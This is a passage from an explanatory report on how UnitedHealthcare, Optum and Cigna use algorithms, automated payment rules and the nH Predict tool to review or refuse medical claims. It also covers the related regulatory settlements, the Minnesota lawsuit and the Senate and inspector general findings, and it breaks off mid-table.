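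The session count seems to have influenced the reviewers' decisions, although officially the threshold only selected cases and the reviewers applied clinical guidelines. Waldman spoke to seven former employees who had worked with ALERT. Several said they rarely found inappropriate care, and that they questioned treatment because it had passed the allotted number of sessions.

Regulators also alleged that United paid care advocates bonuses for productivity and pushed them to change the treatment or refer the therapist to peer review in 20% of their cases. At one point advocates were referring 40%. If therapy were excessive in only five of an advocate's 100 flagged cases, the advocate would have to challenge 15 therapists whose patients need their sessions to reach 20. The company denied the regulators' allegations and the former employees spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how strictly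 managers enforced the target.

Optum staff told California's regulator that ALERT did not issue denials, which was accurate because a peer reviewer made the final decision. In May 2026, Noel gave an assurance that UnitedHealthcare does not use AI to make decisions to deny care. That would have been just as true of ALERT, so the assurance does little to rule out a similar program.

### Why regulators found it unlawful

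The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 bars health plans that cover mental health care from limiting it more strictly than medical and surgical care. The law applies to copays, visit limits, and less visible restrictions, such as how a plan chooses whose treatment to review.

ALERT applied to all psychotherapy visits. The U.S. Department of Labor alleged that for medical care, UnitedHealthcare used outlier management only for some combination of physical, occupational and chiropractic therapy, and not for other services that involve repeated visits, such as speech therapy and home health care. The department also alleged that the company had not given patients details of the program.

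The California Department of Managed Health Care found a similar imbalance when it reviewed UnitedHealthcare's HMO plans in the state. Five of the six files it examined on mental health office visits involved ALERT, and it found nothing comparable for medical care (*Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation*, 2018). The company's staff admitted that it was effectively using claims to decide whether care was necessary.

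The company replied, on a related point, that routine therapy needed no prior authorization, which was less strict than the automatic approvals some medical services received. This did not change the regulator's finding on ALERT. An insurer can therefore stop requiring approval before treatment and still break the parity law through its later checks.

Regulators found that United refused to pay for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York between 2013 and 2020. The sessions were worth $8 million, or about $235 each. United calculated that each use of ALERT saved it about $330 per member.

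The cases did not settle how many of those patients needed the therapy. Parity law requires plans to treat mental health and medical care equally, so an insurer could break it even if every session it refused was unnecessary. Waldman notes that the regulators' court filings did not specifically address whether the refusals met medical guidelines. Some patients were hospitalized after losing their therapy, which suggests at least some of the refusals were dangerous.

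### What the agreements covered

Each regulator could act only on the plans it oversaw.

| Regulator | Plans covered | Payment | Change to ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2018 | UnitedHealthcare's HMO plans in the state, with about 487,000 members | None in the regulator's report | The company told Optum to stop using it to judge medical necessity |
| Massachusetts, February 2020 | Harvard Pilgrim plans in which the insurer paid the claims | $275,000 | No more refusals of routine therapy; reviews could continue under conditions |
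| New York and the US Labor Department, August 2021 | Employer plans nationwide that pay their own claims, and insured plans in New York | $3.6 million to patients, plus penalties | No more refusals through ALERT |

Harvard Pilgrim is a separate insurer that had hired Optum to manage its mental health coverage. The $275,000 also settled complaints about inaccurate lists of doctors and low pay for mental health providers. Harvard Pilgrim and Optum denied wrongdoing.

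The part of the 2021 settlement that concerned ALERT was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Insurance Journal (2021) put the total at about $15.7 million, of which $13.6 million was for patients. But $10 million of that was for a separate practice, in which United based its payments for out-of-network therapy on rates 25% to 35% lower when a psychologist or counselor provided it than when a physician did.

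*A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* (2021), by the Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, puts the ALERT share at $2.5 million for members of employer plans that pay their own claims and $1.1 million for other members. The total, $3.6 million, is less than half of the $8 million in claims that United refused in New York alone. The penalties for both practices came to $2,084,249, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M*. United denied the allegations and admitted no liability. An administrator had finished paying patients by May 2022, according to Becker's *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare coverage*.

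Accounts differ on how much United gave up. The Kennedy Forum wrote that United had agreed to stop using ALERT. But in answers released with those of CMS (2024), the Labor Department told ProPublica only that United had said ALERT "no longer results in denials of care". The department added that United could deny care through other review programs if they complied with federal law. By the department's account, United could keep flagging patients and calling their therapists.

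The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office limited these calls in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which requires Optum to let therapists answer in writing instead of by phone and bars it from suggesting that a review could end in a refusal. After reviewing a patient's routine treatment, Optum must wait at least six months before reviewing it again. The agreement defines ALERT as any algorithm-based process "however named" that identifies and reviews routine outpatient care, so Optum could not avoid the conditions by renaming the program. The conditions last until about 2030.

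The same agreement lets the insurers use algorithms to monitor billing and look for fraud, provided they respect parity. It probably permits Noel's plan to flag providers with unusual billing.

### What ProPublica found in 2024

In November 2024, Waldman reported that Optum was running a similar program called Outpatient Care Engagement. ALERT's former director oversaw the new program's more than 50 care advocates, who used nearly the same script as ALERT and called therapists from the same phone number. The program flagged up to 10% of cases, compared with up to 15% under ALERT.

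Most of the plans involved were outside the reach of the earlier agreements. The reviews took two forms:

- In about 20 state Medicaid programs, Optum held "consultations" with the therapists of patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months, or two a week for at least six weeks.
- In plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid, in about 18 states and Washington, D.C., it questioned whether routine therapy was medically necessary. It did the same for psychological testing and a common autism therapy in about 20 state Medicaid programs.

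The first threshold was only slightly looser than the old one. Eight months is nearly 35 weeks, so a patient with weekly appointments could miss three and still be over the limit. The second form of review could end in a refusal. For routine therapy, Optum used it in plans that federal parity law does not cover, as CMS confirmed. Optum may have chosen those plans for that reason, but the documents Waldman describes do not establish its motive.

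Internal documents estimated that "outlier management" would contribute to savings of up to $52 million. That is less than 0.1% of UnitedHealthcare's Medicaid revenue the year before, which was $75 billion. But Medicaid insurers often receive a fixed amount per member and can keep some or all of what they don't spend, so the company had a direct interest in even a modest reduction in therapy.

Optum still set a target of 160 reviews for each employee who judged medical necessity, and the average was 180. Unlike the earlier target for changing or challenging treatment, this one counted reviews, so it put less direct pressure on employees to find fault, though it could still encourage hurried decisions.

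Christine Hauser, an Optum spokesperson, said that the company had discontinued ALERT, that the new program was separate from it, and that the new program's reviews complied with parity law. She said one category of review was voluntary and did not lead to refusals. Tennessee's Medicaid agency likewise said that therapists there could decline to take part without consequences. Hauser did not explain why a recent company manual for Louisiana still described the original ALERT program as operating.

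Two therapists described a less friendly process. Jordan Bracht in Oklahoma was seeing two patients with dissociative identity disorder twice a week. A care advocate left a message saying that the cases would go to peer review if she didn't respond within a week, and reviewers pressed her to say when the therapy would end. Bracht told Waldman that many of her clients were suicidal and would end up in the hospital if she had to cut their care.

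In Virginia, United flagged Chanelle Henderson's practice for long sessions, which she said her patients needed because the practice specialized in trauma. The reviewer moved on to other patients and then escalated the case, which led to an audit of the whole practice going back two years. United demanded back about $20,000 it had paid for sessions. Henderson and her partner hired a biller and sent hundreds of pages of records, and United halved the demand. Neither United nor Virginia's Medicaid program answered Waldman's questions.

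Two therapists' cases are too few to show how often this happens. But Henderson's is the closest precedent for the 2026 plan, because the company first looked at how a provider billed, then called to discuss it and finally demanded money back.

In *Ryan S. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (Clifton, 2024), a federal appeals court considered a patient's claim that UnitedHealthcare reviewed outpatient, out-of-network mental health treatment more strictly than comparable medical care. The court allowed the parity claim to proceed, which means only that the allegations were strong enough to be heard. ProPublica has since reported, in its *Mental Health* coverage, on UnitedHealth's limits on autism treatment and on a Labor Department finding that insurers had failed to comply with the parity law.

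### Comparing ALERT with the 2026 plan

| | ALERT | The 2026 plan, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Outpatient psychotherapy | Some outpatient surgeries, diagnostic tests, outpatient therapies and chiropractic care |
| Whom the software flags | Patients and therapists | Providers |
| First contact | A scripted call about the treatment | A one-on-one conversation about unusual billing |
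| If the provider disagrees | Peer review, which could end payment | Not disclosed |
| Special legal protection | Mental health parity law | No equivalent for medical care |

The ALERT comparison exaggerates the danger to patients who need a single test or operation. Therapy continues for months, so a flag at the 21st visit could prevent the 22nd, but a patient has already had an echocardiogram by the time the insurer refuses to pay for it. Such refusals may still make doctors more reluctant to order the next test or operation.

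Physical therapy and chiropractic care are much closer to psychotherapy, because patients return week after week and the insurer can intervene partway through. The plan also seems least new for these services. If the Labor Department's complaint is right, UnitedHealthcare was already using outlier management for some of these visits before 2021. A physical therapy patient who no longer needs approval to start treatment could still lose coverage in the middle of it.

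Flagging providers is in principle fairer than flagging patients. A very ill patient who sees a therapist twice a week crosses ALERT's threshold in six weeks, but doesn't necessarily make the therapist's whole practice look unusual. This advantage is smaller for specialists like Henderson, most of whose patients need more care than average, and it is lost if the company responds to a flagged provider by reviewing patients one at a time.

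UnitedHealthcare's promise to begin with a conversation is weak evidence that the new approach will be gentler, because ALERT also began with one. Therapists experienced those calls as interrogations because a refusal could follow and, if regulators were right, the caller had a target to meet. UnitedHealthcare could address much of this concern by saying whether the employees who contact outliers have such targets, and what happens to a doctor who listens but doesn't change anything.

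Doctors who provide medical care would find it harder to challenge a similar program in court. The case against ALERT relied on parity law, which protects mental health care by comparing its coverage with that of medical care. Cardiologists and their patients have no such law, so they would have to rely on appeals, contracts and general rules on fair claims handling.

The 2026 plan could weaken therapy patients' protection. The Labor Department objected that United monitored all psychotherapy but only a few medical services. If UnitedHealthcare now looks for outliers across much of medicine, it can more easily argue that a program like ALERT treats both kinds of care alike. It would still have to show that its thresholds and reviews were no stricter for therapy, which would be hard if a rule flagged ordinary weekly sessions.

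## Automatic payment rules applied after treatment

Under ALERT, software selected cases for people to decide. Insurers also have payment rules that software can apply by itself, and a claim can fail one of these rules even if the service needed no prior approval. UnitedHealthcare introduced a set of such rules for laboratory tests in December 2025, five months before it announced its cut in prior authorization.

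### Which laboratory tests the rules cover

UnitedHealthcare (2025) calls its method "automated post-service, pre-payment policy enforcement". It began with 18 policies for commercial plans. Each policy applies to one kind of test or one condition, such as influenza, Lyme disease, chronic heart failure or nail fungus. The software checks claims for tests done in doctors' offices, hospital outpatient departments and independent laboratories. Tests in emergency rooms, observation units and hospital wards are exempt.

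The policies took effect on December 1 in most states and in April 2026 in the last three, North Carolina, Nebraska and Rhode Island. UnitedHealthcare (2025) announced similar rules for Medicare Advantage, also effective December 1. The company has added Medicaid programs state by state, and UnitedHealthcare (2026) was still extending the influenza policy to Indiana and Tennessee in October.

One simple rule limits payment for the A1c test, which measures average blood sugar over roughly three months. Under UnitedHealthcare's *Diabetes Mellitus Testing Policy, Professional and Facility* (2025), the company pays for one test every 90 days for a patient with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, no matter who orders or bills for it.

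Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes has the test at his family doctor's office on January 5, and a specialist orders another on March 20. Only 74 days have passed, so UnitedHealthcare can refuse the second claim. The laboratory that did the second test may not have known about the first. If the claim had listed any diagnosis other than diabetes, the limit would not have applied.

UnitedHealthcare can also refuse payment for reasons other than frequency. Under its Medicaid policy for flow cytometry, which sorts cells and helps diagnose blood cancers, UnitedHealthcare (2026) pays for certain codes only for listed conditions, limits how often it will pay, and never pays for some uses in routine cancer care.

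Some of the policies are narrower than their names suggest. In Medicaid, UnitedHealthcare's *Iron Homeostasis and Metabolism Policy, Professional and Facility* (2026) rules out payment for only two specialized codes and does not affect payment for ordinary iron tests. BenefitsPRO, an employee benefits trade publication, had reported more broadly that the new system would apply to "iron tests".

In April 2026, UnitedHealthcare began denying vitamin D tests unless the claim has an approved diagnosis code, with a limit of four tests a year (UnitedHealthcare, 2026). It added five more policies in September, including one for allergy tests, one for vitamin B12, and one under which it pays nothing for laboratory tests meant to predict whether a tumor will respond to chemotherapy (UnitedHealthcare, 2026). In seven states, these five policies started on October 1, the same day as the cut in prior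 authorization.

### How a laboratory can contest a refusal

If the doctor's office gave the wrong diagnosis code, the laboratory can usually send a corrected claim. Otherwise, insurers generally let it ask for a reconsideration and then appeal. The diabetes policy has no stated exception for, say, a patient who has just changed medication, but UnitedHealthcare reserves "reasonable discretion" in individual cases, so the laboratory could argue that this patient needed an earlier test. It would have much less basis for arguing over a test that the company never pays for.

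The laboratory also probably lacks the evidence it needs, because the ordering doctor holds the medical record. The doctor loses nothing when the insurer refuses to pay the laboratory.

For a cheap test, an appeal may cost more than it recovers. Suppose an A1c test pays $10, an appeal costs $7.50 in staff time, and half of appeals succeed. The laboratory would spend $7.50 to recover an average of $5, so it would do better to accept the denial, even if it thought the insurer was wrong. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the rules work well.

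### The radiology report rule

A doctor who both takes and interprets an X-ray in the office can bill for the two together under one "global" code. Since April 1, 2026, UnitedHealthcare has required a full written report when a doctor bills a global code and an office visit for the same patient on the same day. Without the report, the company treats the interpretation as part of the visit and pays nothing extra for it.

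For example, an internist who X-rays a coughing patient might glance at the image and write "no pneumonia" in the visit notes. UnitedHealthcare considers this a review, which the visit fee already covers. If a radiologist at another practice interprets the image and bills for it, no separate report is necessary, according to Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare adds new reporting hurdle for radiology reimbursement*.

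The company had applied the same requirement since October 2024 to doctors who billed for the interpretation alone. It has a reasonable case for both versions, because it would otherwise risk paying twice for a quick look. But the rule also makes work for doctors who were billing correctly, since they now have to attach their full reports. An automated message the company calls a Smart Edit explains how to send the report.

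### Cigna's downcoding policy

An insurer can also pay a claim at a lower level than the provider billed, which is called downcoding. Doctors bill office visits at levels based on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time the visit took. On October 1, 2025, Cigna began a policy called R49 that lets it pay for some visits billed at the two highest levels at a lower level. The reduction is one level at most, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy*.

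Cigna pays the lower amount first, and the doctor has to object to get the rest. The American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions* explains that the doctor can send the medical record and ask for the difference, then appeal if Cigna still disagrees. If the higher level pays $130 and the lower one $90, a doctor with 500 downcoded visits receives $20,000 less until the staff contests them.

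Cigna's policy targets doctors who bill high levels for routine care more often than their peers. Murphy, in *Cigna auto-downgrade of high E/M levels a troubling start*, writes that Cigna then uses what it calls "claim-based criteria as a screening mechanism". The criteria include the patient's main diagnosis, according to Cantrell (2025) in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*.

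In a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy, the American Medical Association (2025) objected that a diagnosis doesn't reliably show how much work the doctor did. A patient with chest pain may need a long examination and several tests before the doctor can rule out a heart attack. If the cause turns out to be heartburn, the claim may list only heartburn, which makes the visit look easy. The association also complained that Cigna accepted requests for reconsideration only by fax and had not disclosed which details on a claim trigger a cut in payment.

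The association accepted some checks. It said that insurers could ask for records from "outlier physicians whose coding patterns differ significantly from their peers", and suggested teaching doctors to code correctly before cutting their pay. Tim Noel proposed a similar approach for UnitedHealthcare eight months later. Doctors' groups may therefore accept billing analytics more readily than automatic cuts, as long as someone reads the records before the insurer withholds money.

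Cigna says its policy follows the association's own coding guidelines, makes payments more accurate and affects few doctors. It first estimated that R49 would affect about 3% of the network providers who regularly bill the higher levels. It later told The Baltimore Sun that the policy affected about 1% of the physicians in its network, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. Both figures can be correct if about a third of Cigna's physicians regularly bill those levels. Cigna can release a doctor from the program after reviewing their claims.

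Some physician groups called Cigna's downcoding policy illegal before it began, according to *Cigna Intends to Unilaterally Downcode E/M Claims* (Gale, 2025). California regulators agreed to review it. Cigna held off on the policy in its HMO plans there and agreed to a 30-day pause in PPO plans for which it pays the claims, BenefitsPRO (2025) reported. Anthem Blue Cross postponed a similar policy in California until March 1, 2026, according to DistilINFO's *Anthem Pauses E/M Downcoding Policy Review*.

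Maryland went further in March 2026, when it fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop downcoding claims automatically, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Maryland fines Cigna $80K, demands halt to automatic downcoding*. Cigna must instead formally dispute a claim and ask for more documentation. The company said it would continue "limited reviews of certain claims" in line with state law. Such state actions have limited reach because federal regulators oversee the plans in which employers pay the claims.

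### Fixed rules, statistical flags and machine learning

News coverage can make all of these checks sound like AI, but they work in different ways.

| Method | What the software does | Example | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Applies a condition that people wrote in advance | One A1c test in 90 days | Refusing a test for a patient who had a good reason for an early repeat |
| Statistical flag | Compares a provider with similar providers | Cigna's search for doctors who bill high levels unusually often | Flagging a doctor whose patients are sicker |
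| Machine-learning model | Learns from past claims which patterns to look for | Optum's data mining for outliers | Flagging a rare but proper kind of practice |

UnitedHealthcare's laboratory and radiology rules are fixed, and counting the 90 days doesn't require AI. Cigna's R49 policy seems to use a statistical flag to select doctors and a set of criteria to select visits. Cigna may use machine learning somewhere in the process, but the policy as described doesn't require it.

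A laboratory can work out from the diabetes policy whether UnitedHealthcare will pay. To predict how Cigna will apply R49, a doctor would need to know how Cigna chooses peers and how much difference from them it allows. A machine-learning model's results are even harder to predict if the insurer can't explain what raised the score.

Noel's assurance that AI does not make decisions to deny care does not cover fixed rules, which software can use to refuse a claim without involving AI or a person.

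### Are providers' AI tools raising costs?

Insurers say they are tightening payment partly because providers now use AI to document and code care more intensively. UnitedHealth projected a 10% rise in medical costs for 2026 and named this as one of the causes.

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the notes, and they may record problems that the doctor discussed but would not have typed. Coding software can then suggest a higher billing level for the visit. Suppose a practice bills 40 of its 100 visits at $130 and the other 60 at $90, for a total of $10,600. If new software moves 15 visits to the higher level, the total becomes $11,200, and the insurer pays almost 6% more for the same patients and the same care.

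Those 15 visits may have deserved the higher level, in which case the software corrected underbilling that had saved the insurer money. If the notes describe work that nobody did, the claims are false. An insurer can't tell which happened by counting codes. It would have to compare the notes with what happened in the visits.

Independent evidence supports parts of the insurers' account. BenefitsPRO reported that health care analysts expected the underlying cost of care to rise by 9% or more in 2026, roughly in line with UnitedHealth's projection. But a forecast of total costs can't show how much of the rise comes from AI. Shekhar and colleagues found that some hospitals were coding intensively in 2017, before AI scribes were common, so intensive coding evidently doesn't require AI, though such hospitals might well use it for that purpose.

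Since January 2021, doctors have also been able to choose the billing level of an office visit by total time or by the difficulty of the decisions, with less paperwork than before. This change in coding rules could have raised the average level without any AI. A better test of AI's effect would follow the same doctors before and after they adopted a tool, alongside similar doctors who didn't, and check a sample of their records.

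The American Medical Association maintains that most physicians code properly, and it asked Cigna for the data behind R49. Both organizations have money at stake, so neither's claims should count for much without such data.

AI coding is also a poor explanation for the laboratory rules, and general cost pressure is a better one. A limit on A1c tests reduces the number of tests UnitedHealthcare pays for, but it doesn't address visits billed at too high a level.

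### Are refusals moving from before treatment to after it?

Some critics expect UnitedHealthcare to make up for its cut in prior authorization by restricting payment after treatment. In *UnitedHealthcare Is Dropping Prior Authorization for 1,700 Codes*, Terzo (2026) warns that Medicare Advantage members face new hurdles that "could still leave claims unpaid".

UnitedHealthcare has added checks after treatment. In March 2026, besides the laboratory and radiology rules, it began enforcing a ban on contradictory diagnosis codes in outpatient claims, such as codes for both the inherited and acquired forms of the same disease. From October 1, it also refuses outpatient hospital charges in 93 billing categories if the hospital leaves out the procedure code.

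But the new refusals after treatment do not necessarily replace refusals that used to come before it. Routine blood tests like the A1c generally needed no prior approval, so the company had no earlier refusals to shift. The codes it freed from prior approval in October are mostly for procedures and seem to overlap little with the tests in its laboratory policies. The company is also still adding checks before treatment. UnitedHealthcare's *September monthly overview* (2026) announced a new approval requirement, starting December 1, for some embolizations, in which a doctor deliberately blocks a blood vessel.

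Testing the critics' claim would require data on refusals both before and after treatment for the billing codes that no longer need prior authorization. The figures below are invented and assume that doctors want to provide the same 1,000 services in each case.

| | Before October 2026 | Afterward, if refusals disappear | Afterward, if refusals move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests refused before treatment | 20 | 0 | 0 |
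| Claims refused after treatment | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A rise in claim refusals from 10 to 30 would still need to be compared with the change for codes that continue to require approval. If refusals had tripled for those codes too, a general change in payment rules would be the more likely cause. The count should also include downcoded claims, which insurers may record as paid, and claims for which the company demands money back after a later audit.

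Claim-denial figures for 2025 can only serve as a baseline for testing the prediction, because the year ended nine months before the October cut. Figures for 2026 will include only three months under the new lists, and the company will still be processing some December claims in 2027. Marketplace insurers report their figures to the government as totals for each plan, which don't show what happened to a particular code. The prediction could well prove right, but the earliest good test would use claims from 2027, broken down by code.

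### The pledge of December 2, 2026

At the Forbes Healthcare Summit in New York on December 2, Noel promised that in 2027 UnitedHealthcare would change coverage rules only twice a year, with 90 days' notice, and would pay doctors faster. Pifer Parduhn reports that a broader announcement is due soon.

The notice period would have made little difference to the rules described here, because UnitedHealthcare posted the first laboratory policies 84 days before they took effect, announced the radiology rule 89 days ahead and posted the September policies 92 days ahead. The twice-a-year limit could matter more, since the laboratory rules for commercial plans started on six different dates between December 2025 and October 2026, partly because they took effect later in some states.

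However, Noel referred to coverage rules, while the company classifies its laboratory and radiology rules as reimbursement policies. If the pledge excludes those policies, UnitedHealthcare could keep changing them as often as it likes.

Insurers can pay faster and still apply fixed rules, since software can apply them almost at once. But faster payment leaves less time for a person to request and read medical records before the insurer pays. If UnitedHealthcare still wants to check those records, it may do more of that in post-payment audits.

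## The nH Predict lawsuit and the claim that AI does not deny care

A federal lawsuit in Minnesota is the closest test so far of Tim Noel's assurance that UnitedHealthcare does not use AI to make decisions to deny care. It concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Older patients and their families allege that the company used those estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early. UnitedHealth says doctors made every decision to deny coverage.

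### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict came from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

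Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the software draws on a database of 6 million patients and considers a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of what the software estimates. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and whether they might have to return to the hospital.

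These estimates help naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, plan for a patient's return home. If a woman with a broken hip will probably go home in about 17 days, a coordinator can order safety equipment and arrange home care before she leaves.

The same estimate can affect when the insurer reconsiders her coverage. Medicare covers a stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide, so naviHealth reviews each case periodically. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the review dates, though the company says the coordinators make the final choice. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who, unlike the coordinator, can refuse coverage. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing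 stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

By the company's own account, then, the software influences when a patient's coverage comes up for review. The plaintiffs go much further and allege that it determined when payment would stop. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes their charge that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals". The timing of a refusal can't show whether they are right, because if the tool estimates 17 days and a medical director ends coverage on day 17, the doctor may have studied the case carefully or simply accepted the estimate.

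### The first two patients

The families of two Wisconsin men filed the lawsuit in November 2023. One of the men, Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022, and in June a doctor ordered intensive physical therapy. Around July 20, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility, saying he could leave safely. Lokken lost several appeals. He and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until his death.

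Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke in October 2022 and was supposed to receive at least 100 days of post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for more than 20. His wife appealed and won, but after 40 days the company refused again. His care cost more than $70,000 over 10 months.

UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken had physical therapy in early July 2022 and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies the central allegations.

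### What the 90% error rate counts

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal administrative judge later reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If both figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180 times. Nobody has tested the other 99,800, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from well under 1% to close to 100%. It is probably below 90%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Even if 10% of the untested refusals were wrong, almost 10,000 patients would have lost coverage they were entitled to.

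Lokken's case shows why this is a poor measure. He lost his appeals, so the refusal that led to the lawsuit counts as correct.

The 90% figure doesn't measure the software's accuracy either, which would require comparing its estimates with how long patients needed care. Even comparing the estimates with how long patients stayed could mislead, because if an insurer stops paying on the estimated date, many patients will leave around then, making the estimate look accurate.

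### The company's defense and the court's rulings

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

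That makes the case a much better test of who made the decisions than of whether they were right. The plaintiffs could win even if every patient was ready to go home, and UnitedHealth could win on the grounds that doctors made the decisions, even if those doctors were often wrong.

On March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to a wide range of company documents going back to 2017 (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. It must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not require the company to hand over the source code or the data behind the tool. Without them, outside experts will struggle to measure the tool's accuracy.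 For the contract claims, though, accuracy matters less than how often medical directors departed from the tool's estimates, which company records might show.

Elkins deferred the question of whether the software makes coverage decisions. The court had not allowed the case to proceed as a class action by September 2026, so for now it covers only the named patients. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

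Some of those dates may have changed. At a hearing on September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose other changes to the schedule. It also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally prevents customers from winning damages that would in effect change a price regulators had approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) had objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier.

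### What the Senate found, and what the company answered

In October 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials* (Snowbeck, 2026) reports that the three insurers denied requests for post-acute care at about three times the rate for other care. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The insurers said that people made every final decision to deny care, but the subcommittee found signs that employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations.

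The rise is suggestive but doesn't show that the software caused it, because naviHealth brought staff and procedures as well as nH Predict. The purchase also came early in the pandemic, when many insurers had relaxed their approval rules, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal.

In 2022, UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. In June 2024, a year after coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests, it refused 12.9%, according to a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If the tool had been causing those refusals, the rate should have fallen. This is weak evidence, because it compares one month with a whole year and leaves out the decisions the lawsuit is about, which are those to end a stay already under way.

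In October 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Noel whether it was still company policy that AI could not make final refusals in Medicare Advantage. In the same letter, he asked which predictive tools the company used and what it had done to keep them from unduly influencing clinicians (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2025). UnitedHealth did not respond to Healthcare Dive's request for comment at the time. In July 2026, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, repeated these questions and requested records of any complaints about AI.

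UnitedHealthcare does not seem to have published a written reply to either letter. Its spokesman, Eric Hausman, told the news outlet STAT that the company does "not use AI to deny care" (Ross and Herman, 2026, *Medicare Advantage insurers face new bipartisan scrutiny over AI and care denials*). The company told the Minnesota Star Tribune, "We do not use AI for clinical denials", Snowbeck reported. The second statement is narrower because it leaves out denials for non-clinical reasons, such as missing paperwork or a wrong code. The company did not say in either statement which tools it uses or how it limits their influence.

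### The inspector general's reports of June 2026

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published two reports in June 2026 on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations handled in June 2024. One was *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives the comparison for long-term acute care hospitals, the senators' letter gives UnitedHealthcare's other rates, and KFF gives the overall rates.

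| Type of facility | Refused by UnitedHealth | Refused by 16 smaller insurers | Refused overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term acute care hospital | 71% | 42% | 65% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 66% | 41% | 54% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12.9% | no figure | 12% |

The inspector general could not tell why some insurers refused so much more than others, but said they might be interpreting the coverage rules in nonstandard ways. UnitedHealthcare called the reports "narrow and incomplete" and said it approves the vast majority of post-acute requests. That can be true even with these figures if most requests are for skilled nursing facilities. If 900 requests were for skilled nursing facilities and 100 for rehabilitation, the company would refuse about 182 and approve 82%.

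The other report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers skilled nursing facilities. Insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that patients or providers appealed, according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%. Like the lawsuit's 90%, these rates cover only appealed refusals. But careful reviewers would be unlikely to have to reverse nearly every challenged refusal, even if those were the strongest cases.

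The company said reversals reflect continued evaluation, especially when it receives new or more complete information. If missing records explain most reversals, the company could avoid many wrong refusals by asking for the records first.

naviHealth's record was worse for people who already lived in nursing homes. It refused them skilled nursing care more than three times as often as other Medicare Advantage members, and at a rate nearly 50% higher than other insurers did.

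None of this shows that any refusals were automated. UnitedHealth refuses requests at the highest rates for the two kinds of hospital where it says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. If so, the company can refuse two-thirds of requests without the tool, and removing AI from its decisions would not by itself make it approve more care.

### Four roles for software

Software can take part in a coverage decision in four ways, and Noel's assurance rules out only one of them.

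| What the software does | Example | Does the assurance rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves care | Instant approval of a routine scan | No |
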